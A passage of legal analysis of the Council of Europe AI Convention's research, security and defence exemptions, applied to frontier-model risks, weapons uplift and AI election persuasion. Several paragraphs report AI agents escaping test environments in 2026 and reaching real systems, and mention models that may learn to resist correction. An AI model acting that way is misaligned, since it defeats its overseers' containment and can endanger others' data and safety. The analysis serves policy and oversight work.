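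Exempt research remains subject to other law. According to paragraph 33, developers should still follow human-rights law, domestic law and recognised standards of scientific ethics. So if the right to life already requires a state to supervise hazardous AI research, Article 3(3) leaves that duty in place and only prevents the Convention from adding to it.

Two of the Convention's own provisions also continue to apply. One is Article 13, on supervised test environments. The drafters were thinking of "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company tries out a product under an authority's supervision and learns what the law requires, and they expected these to help smaller companies in particular. A Party could also use the article to set up a secure facility where officials watch developers test dangerous models, but the Convention would not require the Party to set one up or developers to use it.

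Article 25(2), on the exchange of information, is more useful because it expressly covers risks that have arisen "in research contexts". If the UK and the EU were both Parties and a British agency learned of an escape during a test, the UK would have to share relevant information with the EU where appropriate, even if the test was exempt. This could prevent a second escape, because a weakness in one company's test environment may also exist in another's. The article also encourages Parties to include states outside the treaty in these exchanges, so the United States could take part without ratifying.

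However, a government can share only what it knows, and Article 25(2) does not require developers to tell it anything. The independent experts on the EU's Scientific Panel, who advise on the AI Act, have raised the concern that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Paragraph 34 also limits the exemption in time. A system that comes out of exempt research must "in principle" comply with the Convention once it is available for use, and this extends to its design and development. The paragraph has no effect on a model that is never released. Since a developer cannot retrain a model on the day of release, a Party that took paragraph 34 seriously would have to tell developers in advance which tests to run and which records to keep. Article 16 can also require testing before first use, even though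 such testing is normally exempt, because the duty begins at release but concerns what the developer did earlier.

### Four cases

The choice between the narrow and broad readings matters more in some cases than in others. In each case below, the developer is a private company in a Party that applies Chapters II to VI to the private sector, as Norway has promised to do.

A company might train a model on computers that have no connection to the outside world. On the narrow reading, this training run is exempt because the way the company conducts it exposes nobody to harm, and the Party need not act unless the company releases the model. On the broad reading, the tasks that a model attempts in training resemble tests closely enough to count as "similar activities". The Convention then applies if the model might turn out to be dangerous, and the Party needs a way to identify such runs, perhaps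 by requiring developers to give notice before they begin. The narrow reading seems right here as long as the computers really are isolated, though the company may be mistaken about that.

If an agent reaches real systems during a capability test, as happened in July 2026, both readings lead to the same result after the event. An agent that can enter other organisations' systems may be able to read people's private data, and in a hospital or a power company it could endanger lives, so the test had the potential to interfere with rights. The text refers to potential and does not mention intention, so this holds even if the testers meant to keep the agent isolated and the danger came from an accident. Similarly, a laboratory with a faulty air filter could infect its neighbours even if its staff believe the filter is sound.

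The readings differ over what the Party must do before such a test. On the broad reading, the Party should already have isolation and monitoring rules for any model that might be able to escape. On the narrow reading, a developer that believes its test environment is sealed will also believe it is exempt, and may learn otherwise only when an agent gets out. Anthropic did not learn about its three incidents until after they had happened. The narrow reading is therefore workable only if somebody checks the isolation beforehand. The Italian waste case supports requiring this check, because the duty to protect life includes a duty to investigate, and a state that never investigates cannot know whether the research on its territory is exempt.

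The choice of reading may not matter for OpenAI's incident. If customers could already use Sol when OpenAI tested it, OpenAI had made it available for use and Article 3(3) would not exempt the test. The company could reply that it was testing a version no customer had, such as one with fewer safeguards, and the Convention does not specify when a modified model becomes a new system. The British incident differs because a public body ran the test. If the UK ratified, the whole Convention would apply to the institute's work, unless the government relied on the separate exemption for national security.

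A company might also train a model, decide not to sell it, and have it do AI research for a year. On the narrow reading, the company hasn't made the model available to anyone, since its only users work for the developer, and they use it for research and development in the everyday sense. Because the model is never released, the Convention would never apply to it. The Party would have no duty under the treaty to have the model examined, even if it were one of the most capable in the world and spent that year working on its own successor.

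On the broad reading, research on a model is different from research with a model. Article 3(3) exempts research regarding systems that are not yet available for use. This covers the successor, which engineers are still building. But the model that helps them is already in use, perhaps by a thousand employees every day, so the Party would have to apply Article 16 to it, and "first use" would mean the first use inside the company.

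The broad reading is more persuasive here, however one reads the exception for testing. Paragraph 15 lists "operation and monitoring" separately from development, and a model that does a company's daily work is in operation. The best counterargument is still that the drafters grouped availability with supply. A government that wanted to attract AI companies would probably find it convincing.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the exemption ends on either reading, because anybody can then download the model and run it. Users need only standard software to turn the weights into a working model, so a supporter of the narrow reading would have a weak argument that the weights alone are not yet a system, or that the developer published them only for research. Under paragraph 34, the model's design and development must then comply with the Convention. This duty comes very late for loss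 of control. No single operator can shut down every copy of a published model, so an assessment is useful only if the developer makes it while the model is still exempt.

The exemption might also apply again when someone alters a published model. Suppose a hobbyist downloads the model and removes its safeguards at home. The drafters noted that lifecycle activities may start again when a system changes substantially. On the narrow reading, the altered model is a new system that nobody has made available, so the hobbyist's work is exempt. On the broad reading, the work is not exempt, because the original model is already on the internet and testing a version without safeguards could obviously cause harm. On either reading, a Party could do little in practice about what one person does on their own computer, so the decision to publish is the last point at which it can exercise much control.

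### Whether any exemption would remain

The broad reading of the exception would leave the research exemption in Article 3(3) with no effect. Article 3(1) already limits the Convention to activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which excludes harmless research. The exception, read broadly, would bring all other research back under the treaty. Lawyers try to avoid such a result because they assume negotiators meant every clause to have some effect.

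A supporter of the broad reading can reply that only "testing or similar activities" lose the exemption, so design, data collection and training would remain exempt, even for a dangerous model. But this would give developers a perverse incentive to skip testing, because a company that trained a dangerous model and never tested it would be exempt, while a competitor that tested an identical model would come under the Convention. One could avoid this by treating training as similar to testing, but the exemption would then cover almost none of a dangerous model's development except planning and data collection.

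A middle reading avoids both problems by treating precautions as part of the way in which people conduct a test. The precautions they need depend on the model. An office computer is safe for testing a weak model but not for testing one that can break into networks. Developers of dangerous models would keep the exemption only if they contained the models well enough. This reading gives effect to both the exemption and the words "in such a way", and it rewards good containment. It would probably leave the isolated training run exempt and bring the July tests under the Convention.

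The weakness of the middle reading is that the Convention sets no standard of containment and designates no one to decide whether a system meets it. Each Party would have to do both. A Party that left the decision to the developer would in effect let the developer decide whether the treaty applied.

### The EU's dispute over its own exemption

The EU has been arguing about a similar exemption in the AI Act since the summer's incidents. The two exemptions differ in ways that matter for loss of control.

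| | Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt activities | Research and development | Research, testing and development; separately, AI made solely for scientific research |
| When the exemption ends | The system is available for use | The model is on the market or in service |
| Testing that is not exempt | Testing with the potential to interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | Testing in real-world conditions |

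The Act's exemption for research has limits. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which concerns medical AI, describes the boundary between the laboratory and the real world as blurred. It warns that developers might exploit this by moving a trial abroad or adding live data to a simulation. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that researchers outside the exemption must follow the whole Act, and that these can include researchers in the United States.

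None of this clearly covers an escape. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, describes the Act as "product legislation" built on ideas such as placing something on the market. An agent that escapes from a test has not been placed on the market in the usual sense.

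In September, the European Commission told Soares that developers' duties, including those on loss of control, apply from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents. She also said that the Commission had asked leading developers for information about security, including whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the inquiries to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's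 rules on general-purpose models, found them insufficient.

Some lawyers think the AI Office has no power to act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged escapes of this kind. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. Bot Mutiny also quotes a Commission official from the Euronews report, who conceded that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compared the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

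Scannell's reading of the wording is more convincing, at least for a model that was not on the market when it escaped. The comparison with a virus also weakens the case for the Commission's compromise. Biosafety rules apply inside the laboratory because a leak may be impossible to reverse, and a regulator that could act only after a leak would be of little use. The Commission's position is stronger where the developer already sells the model in the EU, as may have been true of Sol, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk then applies anyway.

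The Commission has also treated at least one test incident as reportable. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after its models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. If the research exemption had covered that incident, OpenAI would not have had to report it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation into such a failure would judge what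 the companies did to prevent an escape, as the middle reading of the Convention would also require.

Internal deployment may also fall outside the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. According to the preamble, these duties do not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could describe a model that does AI research as purely internal, but the Commission could answer that the research is essential to the company's next product.

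The Convention's wording suits these incidents better than the Act's. Under Article 3(3), a test loses the exemption because of its potential for harm, so nobody has to prove that a model was on the market or even that it escaped. But the Convention has no enforcement body, and the EU intends to apply it to companies through the AI Act and its other laws. If the Act doesn't cover tests, the EU will have to find another law that does, or explain to the other Parties how it is addressing a risk that Article 3(3) covers. Laws against hacking punish unauthorised access after it happens and were not written to regulate how a developer isolates a model.

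### What the drafters wrote about control

The Convention does not mention loss of control, but several passages in the treaty and its commentary bear on it. The firmest basis is Article 8, on transparency and oversight, which requires each Party to take measures to ensure that there are adequate oversight requirements suited to the specific risks. Paragraph 65 of the commentary encourages Parties to see that AI systems are designed, developed and used in ways that allow effective and reliable oversight, including by humans. Paragraph 63 gives examples of oversight, including auditing and the continuous monitoring of developing capabilities, which is what a government would need for frontier models.

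They also suggest, in paragraph 64, that Parties could protect whistleblowers from retaliation. This protection is particularly valuable for internal deployment, since a company's employees may be the only people who know what an unreleased model has done.

Article 12, on reliability, is much softer, but its commentary is ambitious. Under paragraph 87, Parties' measures should aim to make AI systems "secure and safe by design", and developers should treat safety as a core requirement and a priority throughout the lifecycle. In paragraph 90, on safe innovation, the drafters observe that certain risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage". Loss of control is likely one of these risks, because engineers may be unable to correct a system that has learned to resist correction. Yet Article 3(3) largely exempts the design stage. Paragraph 34 reduces this conflict for models that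 reach users, but not for models that stay inside the company.

Paragraph 103, on constraints that a system cannot override, comes closest of these passages to a rule against loss of control, although the drafters wrote it for decision-making systems. Such a constraint may also be hard to guarantee. One made of software may not hold against a model that can find weaknesses in software, and the July incidents suggest that developers can overestimate their own barriers.

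These passages are only commentary, so none of them binds a Party by itself. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters may consult the negotiating history to confirm what a treaty's text means, or to settle its meaning where it is ambiguous. The commentary would probably count at least as evidence of what the negotiators meant. It therefore carries some weight in interpreting an unclear phrase such as "made available for use", but much less where the drafters recommend something that the articles do not contain.

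The drafters also worded the commentary cautiously, writing that Parties "are encouraged" to provide for human oversight in general and that constraints should be built in "where appropriate". Even if a court treated every sentence of the commentary as law, a government could satisfy most of these passages with modest measures. It would have more trouble justifying having no oversight requirements at all for a frontier model already in use, because Article 8 itself requires oversight.

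## Weapons, national security and defence

The Convention's research exemption usually ends once people can use a model, but its exclusions for national security and national defence have no time limit. These exclusions depend on the purpose of an AI activity, so the treaty still covers a commercial chatbot even if it helps someone attack the state with a biological weapon. The exclusions do apply to most of the work that governments do with frontier models to protect or arm their own countries.

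### How the exclusions differ

Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's treaty, a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence from the Convention.

| | National security, Article 3(2) | National defence, Article 3(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The Party may choose not to apply the Convention | The Convention does not apply |
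| Whose interests | The Party's own | Not specified |
| Condition | Respect for international law and for the Party's democratic institutions | None |
| Systems with several purposes | The commentary has a rule | The commentary has no rule |

A government could choose to apply Article 16 to its intelligence agencies, and the other Parties could then discuss how well it was doing so. If it applied the same rules to its army, it would be acting only under its own law, and the Conference of the Parties would have no basis for asking about it. The drafters took the defence wording from the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, and they added in paragraph 36 of the commentary that other international law can still cover military AI.

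The condition in Article 3(2) is weaker than it looks. The article excludes security activities "with the understanding that" they respect international law, including human-rights law. If this is a true condition, the Convention would apply to an agency that used AI to spy on people unlawfully. If the phrase only records what the negotiators assumed, that spying would still be excluded. Paragraph 32 doesn't settle which reading is correct. It requires security activities that interfere with rights to have a basis in law and, where the Party's existing obligations demand it, to be necessary and proportionate. A state bound by the European Convention on Human Rights has to meet those standards anyway.

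Neither the treaty nor the commentary defines national security, but the drafters wrote that the exclusion applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to protecting it. They also kept regular police work inside the treaty, including work on threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake. The treaty therefore covers a police force that uses AI to find burglars, but it might not cover the same force when it uses the same tool to investigate a planned attack with a pathogen. The force's own government would decide whether the exclusion applies.

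Other governments might never hear of that judgment because, as Ævarsdóttir (2024) points out in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, the national-security exclusion carries no duty to report. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, examined the draft for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. A Party must declare how it will deal with private companies and then report on what it has done, but it need not tell anyone what it has left out on security grounds.

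### The dual-use rule

The same frontier model may serve a bank, a school and an intelligence service. Under paragraph 32, activities regarding "dual use" systems stay within the Convention insofar as the systems are "intended to be used for other purposes" than protecting national security. If one security customer were enough to exempt a model, the Convention would cover few frontier models.

Suppose a company trains one model and sells it to a bank and an intelligence service. The treaty covers the bank's use but not the intelligence service's. The training served both customers and cannot be split between two sets of rules, so its commercial purpose should be enough to keep all of it under the treaty.

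Biologists use "dual use" for knowledge or research that can both help and harm people. The drafters used it for systems intended for both civilian and security work. A model that contains detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses but is intended only for civilian use is therefore not dual-use in their sense, and it stays fully covered however dangerous that knowledge is.

A rule based on intention also has weaknesses. The drafters didn't specify whose intention counts, and the developer, the customer and the government may each have a different one. Intentions can change, too. A company might train a model solely for an intelligence service and offer it to the public two years later. The model would then have a civilian purpose, and Article 16 calls for testing before first use where appropriate, but the treaty wouldn't have covered the training. Under paragraph 34, a released system must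 comply even in its design and development, but that rule concerns only the research exemption.

The commentary contains no similar rule for defence. A lawyer would probably apply the existing rule by analogy, since otherwise a developer could remove a model from the treaty's scope by selling it to an army. That reading is sensible, but the text does not directly support it.

### One model and four users

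In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a model to the public as a chatbot, and a private group uses it to work on a biological weapon. This is a matter of national security, but Article 3(2) excludes activities that protect national security, and neither the company nor the group is doing that. The company is running a commercial service, so the Party must address the risk, and it must do so under Article 16 if it has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. Only the state's own work against the group, such as using AI to search the group's messages, might fall outside the treaty.

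If a defence ministry buys a frontier model, the developer's civilian business remains covered by the Convention, but the ministry's use of the model to plan operations is a defence matter and falls entirely outside it. Other uses are less clear. An AI assistant that answers questions about ministry staff pensions is connected with defence only because of who the employer is. The Convention ought to cover it, but the ministry could rely on the words "relating to" to argue otherwise.

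The ministry might also want a version of the chatbot that does not refuse questions about weapons. Under paragraph 32, the national-security exclusion applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the activity, so a private developer's work on such a version could fall outside the treaty. In that case, the Convention would impose no requirements on how the company guards it, although a stolen copy would endanger the public more than the ordinary chatbot does. A European state would still have a duty to protect life from hazardous activities.

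A state agency also tests what the model knows about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this kind of work in what its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls "domains critical to national security and public safety". A Party could reasonably treat such tests as protecting its security and decline to apply the Convention to them. It would then have no treaty duty to document the tests or share the results with other Parties, even if the agency had found that the model gave real help with a pathogen. Some secrecy is justified because a full account of what the model got right would help an attacker, but a Party could warn others that the model is dangerous without giving that detail.

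The exclusion would cover only the agency's own activity, so the Party would still need measures to address the public chatbot's risks. If it reported the agency's tests to the Conference of the Parties as one of those measures, as the UK might, it would have difficulty claiming that the tests did not concern the other Parties. An agency's other research, such as tests of how chatbots influence their users, may have little to do with national security.

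Finally, an arms manufacturer builds the model into an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Article 3(4) excludes the weapon's design, testing and military use from the treaty, however likely its operators are to lose control of it. This defence exclusion probably applies even if the manufacturer sells only to foreign armies, because, unlike the national security exclusion, it is not limited to the Party's own interests. However, the Party would have to apply the whole Convention to an armed police drone unless national security was at stake, because the treaty normally covers police work.

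### Evidence on weapons uplift

The chatbot case matters for catastrophic risk only if chatbots give real help. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in biology, by comparing people who can use a model with people who have only the internet.

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. It put chemistry and biology questions to the models and to human experts with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. The experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In 2025, UK AISI reported that the models had far surpassed the experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. It also warned that knowledge alone does not amount to the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory, so it tests whether models can plan and troubleshoot experiments.

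Its most striking result is that non-experts who tried to write a plan for recreating a virus were almost five times as likely to produce a feasible one with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That ratio could describe a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would be very different dangers. Somebody would also still have to carry out the plan to produce the virus.

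*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on work done at a computer. Novices had ample time to answer several sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some sets they also beat experts. The models' safeguards did not prevent this.

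Results from real laboratories are much less dramatic. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the work of recreating a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, so the trial showed no benefit on its main measure. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

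*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which employees without laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria. As is common in such studies, one group used an AI reasoning model and the other only the internet, but this pilot aimed to measure skill, which the researchers regard as a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an untrained person. Trials like this are rare because they can take months to plan and run.

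The studies show that models greatly improve novices' written work and answers to questions, but there is only weak evidence that they improve novices' hands-on laboratory work. The negative result comes from a trial of mid-2025 models, which developers have since replaced several times. People with laboratory training but no knowledge of viruses may also gain more than novices do. Laboratory robots could reduce the need for manual skill, since AI agents can already write instructions that a robot follows to assemble DNA correctly. A government that cited one trial from 2025 as proof that it had nothing to examine would have a weak defence.

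Cyber weapons don't have this obstacle, because a model can carry out an attack itself. In 2026 UK AISI reported that, in one set of cyber tests, the length of tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. The escapes during tests in July 2026 showed that such skills also work against real organisations.

Developers' ratings support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, added safeguards as a precaution in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse, and OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability in July. A court that asks whether a risk is "sufficiently ascertainable" would have direct measurements from the controlled studies as well as the evidence from these precautions.

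### What weapons law already covers

Biological and chemical weapons were illegal long before chatbots became a concern. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states may not develop, produce or acquire biological agents without a peaceful justification, and they must prohibit and prevent such activities on their territory. The private group in the example is therefore doing something that its government is already required to outlaw. But a general-purpose model is neither a biological agent nor equipment designed to deliver one. The duty to "prevent" could arguably include making sure that chatbots don't assist such activities, but the treaty does not specify this and has no inspectors to check compliance.

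The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is stricter. States may not help anyone, in any way, to do what it prohibits, and they must extend their criminal law to people and companies. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit chemical plants and can check quantities of controlled chemicals, but they have no mandate to examine what information an AI model can provide.

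UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) deals most directly with private groups. It requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. Those materials include technology on national control lists, so a government could list a dangerous model's weights and restrict their export. The resolution binds the United States and China, which gives it a great advantage over a treaty with two ratifications. But it does not require a government to find out whether a model belongs on the list.

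No comparable treaty bans cyber weapons. The Council of Europe's own Budapest Convention of 2001 requires states to criminalise hacking and the supply of programs designed or adapted primarily for it. A model that can write any kind of software doesn't fit that description, even if it is very good at breaking into networks.

All of these rules focus on the weapon, the materials or the person with criminal intentions. They lack a duty to examine what an AI model can do before such a person gets access to it. Article 16 partly fills this gap for civilian models, and General Comment 36 links the spread of these weapons to the right to life. But a Party could comply with all of these instruments without limiting how much help a model may give.

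No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them as to any other weapon. States have discussed specific rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference only agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

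Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". He notes that the agreed instrument has no clear content or settled legal status, so states can still argue over whether it will bind them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Even a strong agreement would cover only weapons, not military models that plan operations or search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

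### The argument over the exclusions

The Council of Europe had a legal reason to leave out defence, because its Statute excludes national defence from its work. A protocol would have to deal with the same provision. Governments could also argue that autonomous weapons belong in the Geneva talks, where the main military powers are present. In 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly supported a ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control and named those talks as the right forum. However, any one of the military powers can block an agreement there.

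The Statute doesn't explain the AI treaty's exclusion for national security. Ævarsdóttir argues that the Council of Europe has no similar limit on national security matters, and that its human-rights treaty already applies to intelligence agencies. She also notes that human-rights treaties can cover military interference with rights. Unlike the AI treaty, the organisation's updated data-protection convention covers data processing for national security and allows exceptions. The negotiators could have followed that example.

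Their reason for not doing so was probably political. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exclusions as the usual ones needed to satisfy many countries. Without them, states with large intelligence services or AI-equipped armies might have stayed away, and the treaty would not have covered their civilian models either. This argument is plausible but untestable, and the treaty so far has more signatures than ratifications.

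The exclusions also suit the EU, whose founding treaties leave national security to its member states. The European Commission describes security activities as "excluded from the scope" of the Convention, although Article 3(2) allows a Party to exclude them but does not require it to. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, so none has made its own commitment to apply the treaty to its security services.

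Civil-society groups objected to the national-security exemption during the negotiations. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) argued in a position paper that other human-rights treaties allow states to restrict rights for national security only where the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Under that approach, an intelligence agency would have to justify each departure from the rules, whereas under Article 3(2) it can presume that the rules don't apply. In March 2024, organisations including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ARTICLE 19 asked negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence (ECNL, *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States*, 2024).

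A separate letter to the US secretary of state, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, suggested that if the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could take an exception for itself without asking every other country to give up safeguards. This is a good answer to the argument about participation, at least where only a few governments wanted the exclusion. The Council of Europe's human-rights commissioner also wanted any exemption to be necessary and proportionate. After the treaty's adoption, EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) listed the security exclusion among its main flaws, and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) called it a "blanket exemption".

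The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's institutions. In its statement before the last round of negotiations, EDPS (2024) objected to the draft's very general wording, to any limitation of the treaty to public authorities, and to the absence of "red lines" prohibiting AI uses with unacceptable risks. It did not mention security or defence, but the absence of red lines matters for weapons because, even within the treaty's scope, no clause prohibits a company from offering a model that helps people make them.

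The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) proposed the most concrete alternative. In April 2024, PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) recommended deleting Article 3(4) and rewriting Article 3(2) to cover both security and defence, so that a Party could restrict the treaty's application only where an activity was "necessary" to protect those interests. Governments had sent the Assembly the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) for its opinion. That draft already contained both exclusions, and the Committee of Ministers kept them without substantive change.

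The word "necessary" instead of "related to" would have made a difference for the state agency that tests models. The agency could still have kept dangerous findings secret, but its government would have had to justify also leaving the work without documentation or oversight. An army would likewise have had to justify leaving an autonomous weapon unexamined.

Most critics of the exclusions were concerned about surveillance. For catastrophic risk, the exclusions would do more damage if a government trained its own frontier model for defence, or paid a company to train one for its exclusive use. The dual-use rule would not cover such a model, because it would have no civilian purpose. The Convention would therefore require no tests, containment or oversight, even though a model that escaped from a military computer would be no easier to stop than one that escaped from a company's.

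## Harm to democracy and to society as a whole

A model can seriously damage a country's elections, courts or parliament without killing anyone. It is easier to argue that the Convention covers this harm than that it covers an engineered epidemic, because its title names democracy and the rule of law and a separate article protects them. If the Convention can address any large-scale harm from frontier models, it should be able to address this one.

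### What Article 5 protects

Article 5(1) of the Council of Europe's treaty requires each Party to have measures that "seek to ensure" that AI systems "are not used to undermine" the integrity, independence or effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Article 5(2) requires each Party to have measures that "seek to protect" its democratic processes in the context of AI activities, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

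The phrase "used to undermine" suggests that someone deliberately uses an AI system against an institution. Article 5(2) does not contain this phrase and applies to activities throughout the lifecycle, so it can also cover unintended damage.

The drafters found no agreed definition of "democratic institutions and processes", so paragraph 46 of the Council of Europe's commentary lists features of democracy that Parties "may wish to focus" on. These include effective oversight of the executive, independent media, competing political parties, free and fair elections, the rights of political minorities and independent courts. Paragraph 47 adds that democracy depends on people having "agency", the capacity to form an opinion and act on it, and "influence", the capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf.

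Under paragraph 18, each Party should consider inequalities of power and effects on society in the assessment it makes before choosing its measures, because some harms could become human-rights violations "throughout the whole society" or change the trust between citizens and government. The preamble is broader and encourages states to consider "wider risks and impacts", including those to human health, the environment and employment. But a preamble only helps to interpret a treaty's articles, and no article requires a Party to assess AI's effects on employment.

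The provisions that bear on society-wide harm differ a good deal in strength:

| Provision | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8 | Oversight, and identifying AI-generated content | "ensure" adequate requirements |
| Article 9 | Accountability for harm to rights, democracy and the rule of law | "ensure" |
| Article 5 | Democratic institutions and processes | "seek to ensure", "seek to protect" |
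| Article 15(2) | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | "seek to ensure", as appropriate |
| Article 19 | Public discussion of important questions about AI | "seek to ensure", as appropriate |
| Article 20 | Digital literacy | "encourage and promote" |
| Preamble | Health, environment, employment | "encourage the consideration" |

A Party that must "seek to ensure" something has to make a serious attempt, but it can fail without breaching the treaty. After a manipulated election, the other Parties would therefore have to examine what the government had done beforehand. That is reasonable, since no government can guarantee an honest campaign, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

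### A breach without a victim

Suppose a government uses a frontier model to answer every parliamentary question with thousands of pages of accurate but useless text. Members of parliament can no longer find out how ministers spend public money. No citizen has a right to a well-informed budget committee, so probably nobody could sue. Yet the government has used an AI system to make oversight of the executive less effective.

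Article 5 covers this case because it protects the institution, so a lawyer who relies on it does not first have to show a threat to somebody's human rights, as Article 4 would require. The drafters said they did not intend to create new human-rights obligations, but a duty to protect parliament's oversight is not a human-rights obligation. A government could answer that the commentary also describes the treaty as applying each Party's "existing" obligations on democracy. Even so, Article 5 states a duty of its own and, unlike Article 4, does not refer to other law.

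The disadvantage is that no individual can enforce the duty. Article 14 provides remedies only for human rights violations, so a voter could not use it to complain about the budget committee. Article 9 requires accountability for harm to democracy, and Article 16 requires Parties to manage risks to it, but in practice enforcement would depend on the national oversight body, the press and questions from other Parties.

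### Mass persuasion in an election

A campaign or a foreign government might use a model to hold private conversations with millions of voters. Experiments show that such conversations can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

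Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) describes an experiment in which other researchers had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. This shift was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

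Models now also persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The models changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, which disappeared only when the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person. The advantage therefore seems to come from how much information a model can supply in a short time.

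Getting people to act is different from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The researchers paid all participants, and they suspect that outside an experiment the main obstacle is getting people to talk to a persuasive model at all.

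The US midterm elections of November 2026 give some support to that suspicion. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. Other data showed that people mostly asked chatbots for political facts, not for advice on whom to support. In one audit, most chatbots correctly answered 92% to 95% of questions about how, when and where to vote, though they were less accurate in Spanish.

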